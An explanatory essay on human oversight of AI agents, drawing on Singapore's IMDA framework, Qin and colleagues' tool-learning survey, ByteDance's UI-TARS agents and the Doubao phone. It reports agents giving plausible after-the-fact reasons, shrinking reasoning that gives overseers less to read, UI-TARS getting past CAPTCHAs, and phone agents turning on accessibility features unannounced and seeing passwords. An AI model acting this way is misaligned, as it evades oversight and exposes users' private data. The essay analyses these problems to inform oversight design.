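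IMDA recognises that responsibility can become unclear when so many parties are involved. It tells organisations in its framework to define who is responsible for what, both among their own staff and with outside vendors, and says people remain accountable even when an agent acts autonomously. Version 1.5, published in May 2026, distinguishes companies that provide a platform from those that build a system or app on it. Users also have responsibilities, so organisations should tell them what these are, what the agent can do and what data it can access.

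One of the framework's examples also involves refunds. A customer-service agent offers them to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent, meant to protect revenue, blocks those above a certain amount. Both may be following their instructions exactly, so checking either agent alone would not reveal a fault. Someone in the company has to decide which goal comes first, and it helps to know who before the agents start running.

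This is much more specific than a call to deliberate, but it is still advice. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), presents the framework as guidance that recommends measures to organisations. Whether an injured person can get compensation depends on the law and any applicable contracts. The Philadelphia police had no part in Anthropic's test, and an agreement between a company and its vendors would not by itself have protected the police.

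## Assistants that act for their user: privacy, trust and human oversight

In section 5.4 of the survey, Qin and colleagues describe future assistants they call proactive systems, which they expect to use a person's history to start actions on that person's behalf without waiting to be asked. In the survey's formula, every plan depends on the user's request $q$. A proactive assistant has to infer $q$ from past behaviour, and if it guesses wrong, it can use every tool correctly and still do something the user didn't want.

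Qin and colleagues worry about unintended consequences, including cascading failures, in which one assistant's behaviour affects others in a chain that becomes hard to stop. They give no example, but this could happen with shared calendars. One assistant moves a meeting by an hour, a colleague's assistant exchanges a train ticket to match the new time, and a third cancels a dinner reservation. Moving the meeting back does not restore the ticket or the reservation. Qin and colleagues recommend fail-safe mechanisms and assistants that can identify risks and adapt, but they don't explain how either would work. In the calendar example, even a crude rule would help, such as requiring a person to confirm any change made in response to another assistant's message.

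Some of this is already possible. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes current agents as working proactively and taking many steps before they need a person. To do this, they need broad permissions, such as permission to read the user's calendars, emails and chat logs and use their login details. Even OpenClaw, which can run on the user's own computer, needs such permissions.

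### The data a personal assistant needs

The survey's example of personal assistance is financial advice. The model first reads the user's income, expenses and investment history through financial tools, then looks up market news with a search engine. To write an email, it might draw on old conversations and the user's social network. Qin and colleagues also list browsing history, purchases and records of daily behaviour, and want models to use all of this together. That would make the advice better, but it would also mean that a thief or a careless agent could expose far more about the user. In the financial example, the agent could reveal the user's debts to the search engine by including them in a query.

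"Tool Learning with Foundation Models" identifies two privacy problems. Attackers can sometimes extract personal data that a model memorised in training, and large models usually run on cloud servers, so users have to upload private data to get a personalised answer. The paper suggests processing data on the user's own device, federated learning and, in section 5.2, distillation as remedies.

In federated learning, each device trains on its own data and sends back only changes to the model's parameters. The raw data stays on the device during training, but this doesn't protect a screenshot that a phone uploads to book its owner a restaurant table. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. A company can run the small model on its own machines, which protects data during use as well.

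Small models tend to be less capable, though. In April 2025, ByteDance reported results for UI-TARS-1.5, a later version of the screen-operating agent Qin helped build. The full model completed 42.5 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, while a version with 7 billion parameters completed 27.5 per cent. The gap may not last, since the small version already did slightly better than the 72-billion-parameter model from three months earlier, which scored 24.6 per cent. Even when the model runs locally, the agent can still send private data elsewhere in an email or a web form.

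Section 5.2 raises another difficulty, which is that training such agents takes a lot of data on how people behave. For *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance's team installed a tool on annotators' personal computers that recorded their normal use in the background while they described their thoughts aloud. Such recordings can easily include other people's messages. The team lists checks for duplicates and for whether the recorded actions work, as well as a review by two annotators, but no privacy check.

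### When to ask first

An assistant that asked permission for every action would be safe but nearly useless, so it needs a way to decide when to ask. One way is to use the model's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

In the "Trustworthiness" part of section 5.1, Qin and colleagues describe calibration as unsolved. They cite *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), by Yangyi Chen, Cui and others, which found that larger models performed better but still could not predict their own errors. They add that foundation models remain black boxes and that nobody can predict when a model will call a tool. They want people to discuss thoroughly how far to let AI into their lives before using such models in self-driving cars or clinical trials.

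An invented purchase shows why calibration matters for oversight. Let $p$ be the chance that the purchase is a mistake, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ the cost of interrupting the user. If the user always catches a mistake when asked, the assistant should ask when:

$$pL > c$$

Suppose the purchase costs 500 yuan, all of which would be lost if it were a mistake, and asking the user first causes inconvenience equivalent to 10 yuan. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 2 per cent. If the model estimates that chance at 1 per cent, the expected loss is 5 yuan, so it buys without asking. If the true chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 50 yuan and it should have asked. Over 100 such purchases, the user would lose 5,000 yuan on average, compared with inconvenience equivalent to 1,000 yuan if the model had asked every time.

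Too little confidence is a problem too. If the model states a 10 per cent chance of error and the true figure is 1 per cent, it spends 10 yuan of the user's patience to save 5. People who get many needless questions may also stop reading them. If the user catches only a share $d$ of the mistakes, the condition becomes:

$$dpL > c$$

If the true error rate is 10 per cent, asking the user for approval is still worthwhile when they catch half the mistakes, because it saves 25 yuan. If they catch one in ten, it saves only 5 yuan and approval has become a formality.

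Qin and colleagues suggest that a model should request clarification of vague instructions. But checking which Friday the user meant is different from getting permission to pay, and their discussion of risk contains no rule for approving actions. The simplest rule would require approval for certain kinds of action, such as any payment above a set amount, however confident the model is. It would sometimes interrupt the user unnecessarily, but it would not rely on the model to detect its own mistakes. It also suits harms that are hard to value in money, such as the exposure of a medical record.

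When ByteDance's team trained UI-TARS-2 to use tools as well as the screen, the model's entropy fell steadily. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over its options, and *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* interprets the fall as growing confidence. The model's training score also rose, so some of that confidence was probably justified, but a higher score does not show whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

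Section 5.7 of the survey covers drones, robots and other physical tools, where a mistake can damage property or endanger people. Qin and colleagues suggest uncertainty estimates, fail-safe strategies and continuous monitoring. The calibration problem also affects these estimates. A fail-safe has to suit the machine, since cutting the power is reasonable for a robot arm holding a cup but not for a drone in the air.

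Continuously monitoring an agent is hard for a person, even when the agent only operates a screen. ByteDance's team cut UI-TARS-2's average time per step from 4 seconds to 2.5 by storing the model's numbers less precisely. At that speed, anyone watching it live would have to judge about 24 steps a minute.

### What a record of actions leaves out

Qin and colleagues are more optimistic about oversight in section 2.4 of the survey. They argue that a record of tool calls reflects the whole process by which a model solves a problem, so users can easily understand why it called each tool. This is hard to reconcile with section 5.1, where they describe the same models as black boxes.

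A record might show that an assistant searched for kettles, opened three product pages and bought the kettle on the second. The user could check the price and return the kettle, and an investigator could reconstruct what happened. But the record would not show why the assistant rejected a cheaper kettle, whether an advertisement influenced it, or why it did not ask the user before buying.

Developers can have the model write down its reasons. In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained their agent to write a "thought" before each action. Their recordings of people using computers contained actions but no thoughts, so they added them. In one stage, they gave another model the situation and the next action, and had it write a thought that fitted. An agent trained on such examples learns to give plausible reasons for its actions, which may not be the actual causes.

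UI-TARS-2 describes a pilot study that tried to add reasoning to recorded actions afterwards. It was nearly impossible to reconstruct what the annotators had been thinking, so annotators instead thought aloud while they worked, although a language model then tidied up the transcripts.

*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* also describes how the agent's written reasoning at each step got shorter as it practised tasks on the screen, which gives an overseer less to read. The team suggests this may be because once the agent could predict the right click, it could earn the reward without deliberating for longer.

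### Oversight in Qin's later agents

The *UI-TARS* paper, with Qin as first author, opens by describing autonomous agents as "envisioned to operate with minimal human oversight". This was an ambition for the field, and UI-TARS itself was far from ready to work that way. Its best score on OSWorld was 24.6 per cent, so it failed about three tasks in four.

The agent in the paper can request the user's help through an action called CallUser(), which is available on every device alongside clicking, typing and scrolling. Qin, Ye and colleagues intend it for situations such as logging in. The model decides when to use it, so it works more like a call for help than an approval step.

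The survey also discusses future agents that propose their own tasks, carry them out and reward themselves for success. The aim is for agents to learn with less human labour, so these agents differ somewhat from the survey's proactive assistant. They would still start actions by themselves, but the passage does not repeat the survey's warnings about unintended consequences.

In the notes published with UI-TARS-1.5 in April 2025, ByteDance warned that the model could get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, and that people could misuse it for "unauthorized access or automation of protected content". Three months earlier, the UI-TARS paper had given authentication as an example of when the agent should call the user.

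ByteDance responded that "extensive internal safety evaluations are underway". But it had already released the 7-billion-parameter version for download, and it cannot recall a model from other people's computers if the evaluations go badly. The launch post by ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's AI research team, does not discuss misuse. It covers test scores, games and uses such as collecting information from emails and filling in forms.

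OpenAI took a different approach with its own computer-using agent, Operator. Its *Operator System Card* (2025), published in the same month as the *UI-TARS* paper, reports on safety work done before release, including attacks by outside testers. It lists harmful tasks, model mistakes and prompt injections as the main risks. OpenAI rated Operator's risk as medium for persuasion, the highest level at which its policy allowed deployment, and low for cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

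Those ratings concern large-scale dangers, so a user can learn little from them about whether Operator might order the wrong groceries. Operator was also a product for the public, while ByteDance presented UI-TARS-1.5 as research. But ByteDance was giving its model away, which made testing before release more important. The misuse findings that Anthropic reported in February 2026 included unfavourable results, so they went further than a list of risks.

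UI-TARS-2 followed in September 2025, with Qin as one of two contact authors. It can run commands in a computer's terminal and call outside tools through MCP, so it can do more than an agent limited to the screen. The benchmarks in *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* measure success at computer, phone and browser tasks, software engineering and games. None of them tests whether the agent refuses a harmful request or asks before an irreversible step.

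UI-TARS-2's training may not have taught it much about either. To have it practise general web use, the team chose tasks on 690 websites, leaving out sites that required a login. Those are often the sites where an agent could spend money or read private messages. UI-TARS-2 itself judged whether each attempt had succeeded, using the text history and the last five screenshots. On 300 recordings that people had labelled, it too often passed attempts that had failed. The team found its judgments accurate enough for training, perhaps because a failed attempt still contains many correct steps. That accuracy is weaker evidence that such a judge could supervise an agent with access to someone's bank account.

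Qin and colleagues used step-by-step approval to collect training data. The model proposed actions, and an annotator accepted one or replaced it with a better one. The same arrangement could let users supervise an agent, though it would be slow.

### The Doubao phone

ByteDance said in its April 2025 notes that it hoped UI-TARS would one day help platforms such as Doubao, its AI assistant, carry out more complex tasks. That December, ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE released a phone with a Doubao agent built into its operating system. The notes do not establish that the phone used UI-TARS, and Sacks does not mention the model. There is also no reason to credit or blame Qin personally for the phone.

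The agent has an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets it tap and type in any app as if it were the user, without the app's cooperation or an API. Banks could not tell the agent's actions from their customers', which made fraud harder to detect. Within days, many of China's biggest apps had blocked the phone, including Taobao (shopping), Alipay (payments) and WeChat (messages, bookings and payments). WeChat said the phone had triggered its security controls.

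Defenders of the phone thought the app companies were protecting their business. ByteDance competes with Alibaba, which owns Taobao, and with Tencent, which owns WeChat, and an agent that moves between apps could take traffic and data from both. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Alipay also has its own portal that lets agents use some of its services, which fits this view. But the security concern was also real, because an agent that can press any button is dangerous regardless of business rivalries. Sacks found no consensus in China on which motive mattered more.

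Users were more worried about their data. In a viral video, one user found a bank balance visible on other devices where they had logged in to Doubao. An industry expert told the *Southern Metropolis Daily* that the phone uploads an image of the screen at each step of a task that needs planning, but that ByteDance neither stores the images nor trains models on them. The expert also said that the agent keeps preferences, such as how the user likes coffee, on the phone and only if the user turns its memory on. The survey recommended roughly this split, with personal details on the device and heavy computation in the cloud. However, a screenshot can contain the personal details that were supposed to stay on the device, as well as messages from people who never agreed to have them uploaded.

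ByteDance says it uses the permission only with the user's explicit consent, but consent may not mean much if people cannot tell what they are allowing. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, examined six phones with AI agents that relied on accessibility features, which help disabled people operate a phone. The agents turned these features on without notifying users and could then see everything on the screen, including bank card passwords. Some left the features on after ordering a taxi. Wang Yuan, a Chinese scholar of data law, favours consent that users can adjust as circumstances change, but warns that people stop paying attention when asked too often.

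Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, proposes that Doubao detect higher-risk actions, such as payments and transfers, then suspend itself and return control to the user. He would make this part of a standard, possibly a mandatory one. The rule would not require an estimate of how likely the model was to be wrong, but, as with refunds, the system would still have to recognise the payment button. Banks and shops could recognise payments more reliably if agents had to identify themselves, because they could then require the user's own confirmation on their side.

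Chinese industry contacts told Sacks that regulators wanted to see the phone in use before deciding how to intervene. By March 2026 a financial technology alliance had published preliminary recommendations for agents, but no rule prevented other manufacturers from granting an agent the same permission. ByteDance was already exploring partnerships with Lenovo, Vivo and others. It was also unsettled whether an agent should need permission from each app it enters, or whether a task from the phone's owner was permission enough.
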